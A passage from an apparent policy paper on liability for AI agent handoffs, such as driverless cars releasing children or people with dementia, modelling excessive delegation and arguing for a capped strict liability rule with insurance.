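The main theorem is that if the share is below 1, the equilibrium has more handoffs than would be best for everyone. A simpler example with one developer and invented numbers shows why. Suppose *n* handoffs bring a total benefit of 4√n, so each handoff adds less than the last, and each causes a total cost of 1. The developer adds handoffs until the next one is worth less than the developer's share of that cost.

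| Developer's share of the cost | Handoffs chosen | Benefit | Full cost | Left for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Half | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

At a half share, the extra handoffs use up the whole gain. Doubling the benefit to 8√n would give 16, 36 and 64 handoffs, but the fraction of the gain lost would still be a quarter at a two-thirds share and all of it at a half share. Hoshino's formula for the loss also doesn't depend on the size of the job, the agents' productivity or the scale of handoff costs.

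A share below 1 is sometimes best, because investigations and court cases cost money. Hoshino's ideal share balances the gain from a slightly higher share against the extra cost of enforcing it. At that share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost cuts the loss to about a quarter. Custody records make it cheaper to find out who was at fault, which gives regulators another reason to require them.

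The result assumes that developers respond rationally to the costs they expect, and that a regulator can make them pay. It also treats handoffs as a source of harm to others. But some handoffs protect people, such as a transfer from the car to a staffed day centre, and penalising every handoff would discourage those too. Existing law, by contrast, does too little to discourage excessive delegation. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), someone who delegates can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly, but usually not for delegating too many tasks.

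The game includes only regulators and developers, so it doesn't model whether victims claim compensation. If the law makes a developer pay for all the harm but half the victims never claim, the developer expects to pay for only half. In the example, the developer would then choose 16 handoffs instead of 4. Among young children and people with dementia, the proportion who never claim could be much higher.

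Someone else can sue on behalf of people who cannot supervise an AI agent, but that person may have reasons not to. The California Family Code requires a guardian to conduct a minor's case. A father who gave the car the wrong address may not want a court to examine the trip. The daughter may not want that either if she ignored a warning about the car.

Time limits add to the difficulty. Under the European directive, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 if an injury was slow to appear. If a car releases a four-year-old girl to the wrong adult three years after it reached the market, her claim expires when she is 11 unless someone sues first. If courts knew that half of all victims never claim, they could double the damages to make up for the missing claims, but this has no effect when nobody sues. Fines based on random audits of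 trips would work better because they don't depend on a complaint.

### The argument over strict liability

One proposal would make the company that releases a person pay for any harm from a wrong handoff, even if it took reasonable care. Under this *strict liability*, the woman would not have to show what a careful company would have done. The company designed the door, wrote the checks and holds the records, and it can spread the cost of rare injuries over all its fares.

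*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. In a handoff, that is usually the car company rather than a neighbour with no instructions. But the same reasoning is also a reason not to make the company pay alone, because anyone who bears none of the cost will do too little to prevent the harm. For example, an operator that forgets to send the recipient's name should have to reimburse the car company.

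The main objection is that companies would stop carrying the passengers who need help most. Suppose one trip in 50,000 ends in a wrong release and the average claim is £100,000. That adds £2 to each fare, which most families would pay. At one in 5,000, it adds £20, and many couldn't afford the trip. A company that doesn't know its error rate might refuse anyone with dementia. The woman would then miss scans, or her daughter would have to give up work to drive her. Blind and disabled people could also lose some of the independence that driverless cars offer.

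This worry is serious but mostly a prediction, since there seems to be no documented case of strict liability closing a service like this. Airlines offer some evidence against it. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes them liable without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit, for passengers' injuries in accidents, and they still carry unaccompanied children. The comparison isn't exact, because the convention doesn't cover every mistake at the gate and airlines charge a substantial fee for the service. A higher price may also be appropriate if it pays for a companion. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring AI closely can cost enough to make a human the cheaper choice for high-stakes work.

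Strict liability could also make the company too cautious. If it pays for every wrong release but not for harm caused by delay, it has a reason to keep the door locked even if the woman is frightened or ill. The rule should therefore also cover harm from holding her too long, and protect a company that unlocks the car in an emergency.

A narrow form of strict liability seems best. When someone can't supervise the trip, the company would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for releasing them to anyone except the named recipient or a substitute whom an authorised person had confirmed. Ordinary negligence would cover claims above the limit and all other mistakes. The company would have to carry insurance, which *Delegation Rights* (2026) also suggests for high-risk agent providers. It is unknown whether insurers would sell it at a price families can afford. The European Commission has to report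 on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.
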